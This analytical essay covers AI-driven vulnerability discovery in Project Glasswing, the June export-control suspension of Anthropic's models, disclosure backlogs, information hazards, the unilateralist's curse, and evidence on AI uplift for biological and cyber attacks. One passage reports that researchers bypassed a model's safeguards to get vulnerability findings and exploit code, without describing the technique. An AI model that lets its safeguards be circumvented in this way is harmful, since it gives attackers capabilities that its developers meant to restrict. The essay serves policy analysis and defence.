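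Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in an update of 22 May, reports that within weeks the partners found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they or the model rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where repairs went much more slowly. At the time of that update, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 vulnerabilities as reported and 97 as patched. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

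In the same update, Anthropic reports that business customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a less capable model that was already on sale. Anthropic says this is because these companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure. If so, the shortage of people to make repairs mattered more than the quality of the model.

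At first, partners had to keep their findings within the programme. Some had asked for this because they feared that publicity would attract attackers. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic let them share findings with outsiders, after lawmakers and others argued that secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within six to twelve months.

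### The export-control order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

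The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the government could reimpose the controls, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on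 security policy. At the time, OpenAI's newest model was still available only to about 20 customers whom the government had approved.

Most public information about the basis for the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the risk was small. If its tests are right, the government cut off defenders worldwide over something attackers could do with other models. But officials had to judge within days whether a newly discovered technique would lead to more dangerous ones, and a temporary suspension is easier to reverse than a successful attack. Either way, defenders who relied on these models lost access within hours and had no say in the decision.

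### Who should hold the list of unrepaired flaws?

While the models were still suspended, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to handle vulnerabilities in critical open-source software. One shared team would collect reports, remove duplicates, work on fixes with the maintainers and publish the details later. If an important component has no active maintainer, the team would make the repairs itself. This should help maintainers, because several companies scanning the same library may each report the same flaw, with different descriptions and conflicting patches.

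A team that collects the unrepaired flaws in the world's most important software has a list that any attacker would want to steal and any government might want to control. Maracke set out this objection for the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation based in Europe, in *We All Depend on Open Source*. Maracke supports coordination but expects the list to be under American jurisdiction, where one government could decide who sees it.

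Besides the export-control order, Maracke cites the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which came within days of losing its funding in 2025. The programme gives each publicly known vulnerability a standard number (a CVE) so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. A single American nonprofit runs it with money from the US government.

Maracke proposes a federation of organisations in different countries that hold vulnerability data under common rules. No government or company could cut off the others, and members would promise not to discriminate in giving access to AI security tools. Internationally governed bodies on neutral ground would hold the unpublished flaws. Maracke's models include the International Telecommunication Union, through which countries agree on the use of radio frequencies while licensing their own broadcasters, and the International Atomic Energy Agency,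 which helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for inspections. She also cites the rules that let poor countries obtain patented medicines, and admits that none of these arrangements works perfectly.

A federation would be harder to shut down than a single organisation, but its list of flaws could be more likely to leak. Suppose, for illustration, that any organisation holding the full list has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. With ten independent holders, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. The members could reduce this risk by each holding only the flaws in the projects they look after, but then nobody could easily see that two members were working on the same flaw. The essay does not explain how the federation would handle this trade-off.

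Part of such a system already exists. On 1 July the European Union's cybersecurity agency appointed an organisation to issue CVE numbers under its own authority, so the numbering no longer depends entirely on the American nonprofit. Eclipse also has a stake, because another order like the one in June could cut off its access to Mythos. Valiño, a manager there, described Eclipse as the only organisation based in Europe with that access.

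### What happened to 38,000 findings

By November the gap between finding flaws and fixing them had become much larger. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for all its models:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 | What happens at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | A model identifies a possible vulnerability |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm tries to reproduce it |
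| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm concludes that it is real |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | The maintainers receive a checked report |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Anthropic sends a report without the outside check |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers respond |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers release a fix |

Checked and direct reports total 5,087 across 680 projects. Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of these, up from 6 per cent in May.

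The first bottleneck is review. A model can scan code continuously, but a person has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether it has already been fixed and write a clear report. Six firms do this work, and in a year they had reviewed 17 per cent of the candidate flaws. Anthropic also has many confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, which leaves them with more of the checking.

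The second bottleneck is repair. Maintainers have to understand the flaw, change the code without breaking anything that depends on it, test the result and release it. Between 22 May and 2 November, reports rose by about 21 a day and patches by about three a day, so the backlog of unpatched reports tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At that rate of patching, clearing it would take nearly four years even if no more reports arrived. This is the congestion that Callaghan feared, but the contributions are coming from machines rather than a crowd of people.

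The backlog of dangerous flaws is probably smaller than the number of unpatched reports suggests. Some direct reports are mistaken, maintainers reasonably leave some minor flaws unfixed, and Anthropic may not hear of every fix. Patches also take time, so recent reports inevitably lower the proportion patched. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company found so many duplicates among its reports that three totals fell from October to November.

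Outsiders have questioned the figures. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's more detailed ledger of individual findings. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information and so competes with Anthropic for customers' attention, but these comparisons use Anthropic's data.

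The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. That denial seems too strong, since Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. But many public models can find ordinary flaws, as Anthropic itself argued when the government objected to Fable 5.

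Anthropic partly answers the complaint about trust by publishing a hash for each finding in the ledger, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but when Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company has not changed it. This proves what Anthropic had written down and when, but not that the flaw was serious.

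For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the usual repair deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension if the maintainers are making progress. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw themselves, but it is risky for a project with no active maintainer, because the details could become public before a patch exists.

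### How quickly do attackers act?

Google's researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) estimates that it was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out.

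Patching can still be useful even when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative. If attackers exploit four flaws 20 days after the patch and a fifth 115 days before it, the average is minus seven days, although defenders had almost three weeks to patch four of the five. The average also leaves out the great majority of vulnerabilities, which nobody is known to have exploited.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities that the company added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited about 23 per cent of them by the day their CVE record was published, down from 29 per cent in 2025. Another 15 per cent were exploited within a month. For the other 61 per cent, the earliest evidence of an attack came more than a month after publication, and for 55 vulnerabilities more than four years after. Some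 of these later attacks probably started before anyone noticed them, but organisations that install patches promptly could have avoided a large share of them.

Attackers are using more new flaws as well. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

So far, there is little sign that the large number of flaws found with AI has led to a large number of attacks. VulnCheck knew of attacks on 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI, or 1.3 per cent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* describes this as roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities. The 14 included only one of the 126 published flaws from Glasswing. It is too early to be much reassured by this, because Anthropic had published very few of its findings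 by then.

Publishing a patch for open-source software can also expose the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes the details of a flaw, or 30 days for flaws reported from January 2027, but the changed lines are already public. AI models make the comparison faster, so users have less time to install the patch before attackers can exploit the flaw.

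### Narrow access or wide access?

People who favour restricting the best models point out that attacking is quicker than repairing. A maintainer takes about two weeks to patch a serious flaw, and users may take months to install the patch. If everyone had received Mythos Preview on the same day, attackers could have started using its findings while maintainers were still reading the first reports. A head start also does the most good at a few organisations. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so a repair by one of them protects far more people than a repair by a typical company. In open source, thousands more people searching for flaws would mostly add to a backlog of reports that maintainers already can't keep up with.

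People who favour wide access can reply that no short list of partners can protect everyone. A hospital or a town council has its own software and settings, which nobody at Google or Apple will ever examine. Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Restricting access also lets a company or a government choose who can defend themselves, and in June that choice changed overnight. Nobody selecting trusted defenders in 2024 would have had much reason to pick a database engineer who had noticed slow logins. Wide access could also ease the bottleneck, because many Glasswing partners already use the model to write patches as well as to find flaws.

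The disagreement depends largely on how long the head start lasts and whether defenders use it. Anthropic expected its lead to last six to twelve months. Companies seem to have used the time well where they could repair their own code, as Mozilla did. Open-source projects had patched only about one reported flaw in eight by November, so more months of restricted access may achieve little for them without more people to do the repairs. This is a reason to give maintainers the models and paid help before the public gets the same capabilities, but it does not justify giving everyone an unrestricted model at once, which would speed up attacks immediately and repairs only gradually.

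Anthropic has moved towards such a compromise. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer safeguards for those whose work requires it. Many more defenders can get access this way than through the original partnership, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

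## How does open discovery help people who intend harm?

An attacker who learns of a software flaw needs little more than a computer to exploit it. With most other technologies, someone who wants to cause harm has to learn that a thing is possible, find a method, get the materials, acquire the skill to make the method work and then go through with it. Openness shortens some of these steps much more than others.

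Open discovery can show people who intend harm that something is possible and how to do it. A headline may be enough to show that it is possible. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, points out that merely demonstrating a new weapon makes it more likely that somebody else will succeed in copying it. Publications then supply the method, and they include more of it than they used to. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, describe how researchers now share code, data and recipe-like instructions, sometimes with videos, so that others can check and reuse their work. People who intend harm can use the same materials.

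Openness does less to help people obtain materials, unless the design uses ordinary goods. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) argues that only a few well-resourced actors, such as states, can produce nuclear or biological weapons, while any motivated group can build an armed drone from commercial parts and free software. The Islamic State group has misused such parts and software for almost a decade.

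Skill is harder to learn from publications because much of it is tacit knowledge, although Smith and Sandbrink expect detailed instructions to reduce how much of that knowledge a newcomer needs. Publication probably has the least effect on whether people want to cause harm, but it can give them ideas. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), al-Qaeda began its biological weapons programme because American officials seemed so worried about bioterrorism.

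Suppose a hostile group has a 50 per cent chance of thinking of a certain weapon, then a 20 per cent chance of finding a method, 30 per cent of getting the materials, 5 per cent of acquiring the skill and 50 per cent of going through with the attack. Multiplied together, these invented figures give about a 1 in 1,300 chance of an attack. If publication makes the idea and the method certain, the chance rises tenfold, to about 1 in 130, but most groups still fail because they lack the skill.

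How much publishing a discovery adds to the risk depends on who the likely attackers are. Lewis and colleagues think that easily discovered information can be shared widely if the only likely attackers are few and sophisticated, since they could find it themselves. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, because many of them would never have discovered it on their own.

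### How many people could do it?

The formula for many solvers, 1 − (1 − p)^N, also gives the chance that at least one person attempts a catastrophe in a given year. Here N is the number of people able to cause one, and p is each person's chance of trying that year. If p is one in 100 million, the chance of an attempt is about 1 per cent a year with a million capable people and about 63 per cent with 100 million. Over ten years, the chance is about 10 per cent for the smaller group, and an attempt is almost certain for the larger one.

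These numbers are only illustrative, and p matters most because nobody knows it even roughly. Researchers can estimate how many people have a certain training by counting graduates, but they have no similar way to count people who would attempt a catastrophe if they could. If p were a hundred times smaller, 100 million capable people would be no more dangerous than the million in the first example.

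The absence of past catastrophes when few people could cause one can't establish that it would be safe for many more to have the same ability. Suppose that for 30 years a million people have been able to cause a catastrophe and none has tried. Even if each person's chance of trying in a given year were as high as one in ten million, there would be a 5 per cent chance of a record this clean. At the same rate, 100 million capable people would make about ten attempts a year.

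The formula also assumes that newly capable people are as likely to attempt harm as those who were already capable. Becoming capable now usually takes years of training, during which colleagues may notice that someone is dangerous, and it leads to a career that most people would not want to lose. If the work became easy, people who would never have completed the training could do it, so p might rise along with N. However, many attempts fail. If only one in twenty succeeded, the 63 per cent chance of an attempt would become a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe.

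Michael Nielsen, whose work on networked science Callaghan draws on, now worries about a sudden jump in N. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses the term "recipe for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage. He says nobody knows of such a recipe today, but expects that someone will probably discover one if science continues under its present institutions.

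### The most optimistic researcher decides

Researchers who mean well may still publish something dangerous. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why they will do so too often if each of them decides alone.

Suppose five laboratories independently make the same discovery, and each will publish it only if it believes that publication would do more good than harm. On some scale, the true value of publishing is −1, so all of them should keep quiet. But each laboratory's estimate is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory publishes if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one of the five publishes is

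1 − (1 − 0.16)^5 ≈ 58 per cent.

With twenty laboratories, the chance that at least one acts is about 97 per cent. None of them is malicious or biased, and a typical one judges correctly. The group goes wrong because the laboratory with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome for all of them.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported one or two dozen European rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

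The curse works in reverse when anyone can block a decision, because the most pessimistic judge then determines the outcome instead of the most optimistic one. If five reviewers judge a useful paper with a true value of +1, and each can veto it, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will wrongly do so.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The simplest is for everyone to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This is not always possible, because scientists may not know who else has made the discovery, and sharing the data may be what they disagree about.

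People can also correct their estimates without talking to each other, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than an item seems to be worth. Each person should ask what they would conclude if everyone else had decided against publishing. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally common, each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four.

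Finally, people can keep their own opinion but let the group decide. In the example with five laboratories, a majority vote would wrongly favour publication only about 3 per cent of the time. Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves in this way. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They drew up guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California the following February.

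### Is the curse real?

The calculation assumes that people follow their own impression, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that fully rational people would not. A researcher's choice makes a difference only if nobody else publishes. If the others would have published whenever they thought it a good idea, their silence means they all thought it a bad one, which is a strong reason to stay silent too. But if everyone always stays silent for this reason, silence is no evidence of what the others think, and it makes sense to trust one's own impression again. The solution is for people who favour publication to publish only some of the time.

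Perfect rationality reduces the risk that a harmful paper is published, though not as much as voting does. In one example, 15 people can each publish a paper that is as likely to be good as bad. Their impressions of it are right 75 per cent of the time, and publishing a bad paper is as serious a mistake as withholding a good one. If the paper is harmful, at least one of them will publish it 99 per cent of the time when they follow their impressions, and about 43 per cent of the time when they are perfectly rational. A majority vote will approve it about 2 per cent of the time.

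Real people seem to fall somewhere between these extremes. Lewis, Allen and colleagues ran eight experiments for *It Only Takes One* (2024), including economic games with members of the public and hypothetical scenarios for politicians, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants usually acted alone too often, as the theory predicts. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The first researchers to find a dangerous result may well be in that position.

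A different objection is that acting alone has often done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Li Wenliang's warning about COVID-19 and the release of the virus's genome by Yong-zhen Zhang's team are similar examples. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* concludes that a general rule of conformity would slow progress, and that people should argue about specific harms instead.

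Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the result depends on who gets a vote. Scientists around the world would surely have voted to release the genome, even if the officials who controlled it would not. That seems right, but it makes the remedy harder to use, because people who disagree about publishing will often disagree about who should vote too.

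Armstrong (2016) sensibly argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse matters less when later steps can catch a mistake. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite some doubts, because later tests will probably catch any dangerous side effects. The curse matters most when no later step can catch the mistake, as with new technologies, weak regulation and small risks of extreme harm. Research that might start a pandemic can involve all three.

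### Information that nobody can take back

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the blueprint of a bomb, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea if a skilled person can work out the details. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which people draw attention to something that is already public. An attacker can choose from countless methods, and experts narrow the search when they discuss which ones worry them most.

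A laboratory that withholds a result can still publish it later, but publication cannot be undone. In *Disruptive Technologies and Open Science*, Spitale, Germani and Biller-Andorno (2024), who are committed supporters of open science, make the same point about AI that writes disinformation. They conclude that openness is valuable as a means to other goals rather than in itself. Because publication is irreversible, researchers who are unsure whether to publish have a reason to wait, provided that waiting does little harm. That reason is weaker when another team is about to publish anyway, and it may not apply at all during an epidemic.

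Waiting can also do harm that is hard to see. In 2013, scientists reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence for safety. Lewis, Millett and colleagues explain that this also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually tested the toxin, they found that existing antitoxins neutralised it, so the secrecy had prolonged a false alarm.

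Clumsy attempts to keep information secret may draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices them can infer that the information is valuable. Late attempts to stop publication are especially likely to do this, and the two best-known disputes over publishing research in biology both began after the experiments were finished.

### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person.

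The American government had funded the research, but its biosecurity advisory board examined the papers only after the teams had submitted them to journals. In December the board advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year. A WHO meeting in February favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised papers and supported publishing them, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

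Supporters of publication argued that people monitoring bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. Opponents argued that the papers would make it much easier to create a dangerous strain, and that the teams should never have done the work. Lewis, Millett and colleagues consider the argument largely unresolved. The board's split vote illustrates the curse, since informed people with the same papers disagreed about whether publication would do more harm than good. Meanwhile, anyone who followed the dispute learned that the result was possible.

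### The horsepox paper

In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, with money from Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is closely related to smallpox, which no longer exists outside two high-security laboratories. The work suggested that someone could bring smallpox back without access to either laboratory.

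Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, explains that the horsepox project fell outside American rules on dangerous research, which did not list horsepox and applied only to government-funded research. In Canada, the university's biosafety officers approved the project, but Evans later said that the authorities may not have fully appreciated its significance. Evans belonged to the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, yet according to Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, the committee heard about the work only after it was finished.

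Two leading journals rejected the paper. PLOS One then sent it to a committee on dual-use research, which decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published it in January 2018. Inglesby observes that a paper needs only one willing journal, however many others reject it. The two rejections may have had nothing to do with safety, but even if they did, they didn't prevent publication.

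Critics also doubted that the experiment was needed. Inglesby reports that the CDC, which had samples of natural horsepox, said it would have shared its strain. Lentzos writes that the CDC would not let the team use its samples commercially, which would have mattered to a drug company. A more open review before the work began could have settled whether the experiment was needed.

Experts disagreed about how much the paper would help an attacker. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the WHO committee, said it contained things he would not have known how to do, while some virologists saw no major technical advance. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such work would remain technically challenging even after publication, which limits misuse by some types of attacker. The news coverage was a separate hazard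 because, as Esvelt (2018) notes in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, it spelled out the implications for people who would never have read the paper.

### The skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the best evidence that method and money are not enough. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and several trained scientists, including a biologist with graduate training in virology. It tried for years to make biological weapons and several times released what it had made, but these attacks are not known to have killed anyone. It had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

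Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of the cult for a 2011 study by the Center for a New American Security. They found that its steep hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programmes but distorted how members developed and judged them. This large power asymmetry seems to have hampered the attackers, as Callaghan would expect it to hamper anyone.

Attackers who need secrecy also miss the main benefit of open collaboration. They can read what others publish, but they can't post a failed experiment online and ask strangers what went wrong. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even government programmes struggled because written instructions were often of little use without the people who had done the work before.

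Sceptics add that very few people want to kill indiscriminately on a huge scale, and that those who do can usually find an easier method than biology. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin supports the second point in *Power to the People* (2019), a history of how open technologies reached terrorists. She finds that terrorists tend to choose weapons that are cheap, simple and already widespread, rather than the most advanced ones. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction, and by the early 1880s Russian revolutionaries and Irish republicans were using it in bombings. The Kalashnikov rifle spread to insurgents around the world after the Soviet Union shared the design with its allies.

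This history is reassuring about difficult technologies only while they stay difficult. Dynamite, once a new invention, became useful to terrorists when it became easy to buy and use. The history also mainly covers products that companies sold or governments gave away, so it is better evidence about proliferation in general than about published research.

The need for tacit knowledge does not stop people who already have it. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them. Smith and Sandbrink cite the case as a warning about wider access to materials and methods. Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters suggest that the most dangerous person is someone with both training and intent. Such people are rare, but a technology that replaces some of the training would allow more people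 to cause this kind of harm.

### Does AI supply the missing skill?

AI models might help people who intend harm by answering their questions in private. In an early test that RAND published in January 2024, Christopher Mouton and colleagues had teams plan a fictional biological attack. Teams with a language model produced plans that were no more workable than those of teams with only the internet.

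A plan requires less tacit knowledge than laboratory work, so later tests covered practical problems. In April 2025, researchers from SecureBio and other organisations released the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to solve problems that come up during experiments. OpenAI's o3 model answered 44 per cent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22 per cent of questions in their own areas of expertise. Evidently, a model could put into words much of what people had called tacit knowledge. The following month, Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons.

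Someone who knows the answer may still be unable to do the laboratory work. In a trial that the research organisation Active Site reported in early 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting harmless tasks similar to those in virus work. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 and others only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the central series of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but these differences could have been due to chance.

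The trial is the most direct evidence on whether AI gives beginners practical skill, and it suggests that the barrier was still largely in place in 2025. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect, and AI models have improved a lot since. It also tested beginners, while Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists who were stuck on particular problems. People in that position might benefit much more from an expert adviser who doesn't question their motives.

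## When does shared knowledge help defenders more than attackers?

Defenders can read a published method as easily as attackers can. Openness reduces misuse only when defenders gain more from reading it, so Callaghan's case needs a way to predict when they will.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out conditions for judging whether shared knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. They wrote mainly for AI researchers but compared several fields. Their framework covers deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, so a paper could help attackers slightly more than defenders and still be worth publishing for the medical treatments it leads to.

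### Who gains from a publication?

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers. Researchers often add that a rival laboratory would soon have published the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this argument and ask what decision they would want their whole field to make. That is good advice for a journal or a funder, whose rules affect hundreds of papers, but it is less convincing for a single laboratory whose silence would delay the result by a week.

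Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a finding. If 10 could discover it themselves and 900 could not apply it even after reading the paper, publication helps the other 90. If the researchers also release easy-to-use software that leaves only 400 people unable to apply the finding, publication helps 590.

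Attackers and defenders may both find substitutes for withheld knowledge. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares their waits in a mathematical model of AI release. If the average wait is w years and the chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time, the probability of still lacking one after t years is e^(−t/w). Commey's illustrative waits are about 1.05 years for well-resourced attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. After one year, 39 per cent of these attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still have no substitute, so withholding delays more of the defenders. But the model also includes opportunistic attackers, who have few other routes to the capability. They gain nearly the full benefit of release, which can outweigh the gain to defenders.

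Defenders benefit only if somebody works on a defence and the published knowledge helps with that work. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for example, does not help anyone build a better bunker. Publication can also alert people to a danger, but this achieves little if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology and everyone already knows about it.

Finally, a defence has to exist and reach the people who need it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a small change would remove the weakness or whether the weakness is part of how the system works. They also ask whether one organisation can make the change for everybody, as when a company repairs its own website, or whether millions of people each have to act.

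### Why software is a special case

Software flaws meet most of these conditions. Somebody else will often find the same flaw, programmers can usually patch it within weeks, the patch removes it completely, and many computers install the patch automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore accept that publishing flaws often makes people safer, at least once the manufacturer has had time to prepare a patch.

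They object to other fields borrowing this conclusion without checking that the same conditions hold. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Blaze wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Owners around the world would have had to replace their locks by hand and lose the convenience of a single key. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but publishing such things was normal in Blaze's field.

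Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI research to resemble the locks more than the software, because AI often imitates people. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to abolish. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They reason from examples and don't estimate the size of that fraction, so their argument is better as a warning against assuming that openness is safe than as a general case for secrecy.

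### Does more effort on both sides favour defence?

Callaghan wants many more people to work on problems, but openness could increase the effort of both attackers and defenders. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes when both sides invest more. In two simple models, of ground invasions and software flaws, rising investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

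In the software model, a program contains N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random, and an attacker can use a flaw only if the defenders have missed it. The chance that they missed any particular flaw is (N − D)/N, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D)/N.

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attackers can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws. If each side finds two, the number rises to 1.6, and if each finds five, it peaks at 2.5. After that, the overlap with the defenders' discoveries grows faster than the attackers' total, so the number falls to 1.6 when each side finds eight and to zero when each finds all ten.

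The reversal happens because the number of flaws is limited and a defender who knows about a flaw can block it. Missile defence probably lacks such a limit. Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its missile. If every missile that gets through hits its target, ten missiles produce two hits on average and a hundred produce twenty. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

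The software model treats every flaw that defenders find as fixed. But by November 2026, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If both sides found all ten flaws in the example but the defenders fixed only one in eight, the attackers would have almost nine usable flaws instead of none.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites researcher Andrew Lohn's prediction that AI will probably give defenders more products, and more complex ones, to protect. Lohn also expects AI to help people design less vulnerable systems, so the number of flaws could rise or fall. Defenders would clearly benefit if both sides found the same flaws, which may happen if they use similar automated tools. In the example, if both sides found the same five flaws, attackers would have no usable flaws,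 compared with 2.5 if the two sides searched independently.

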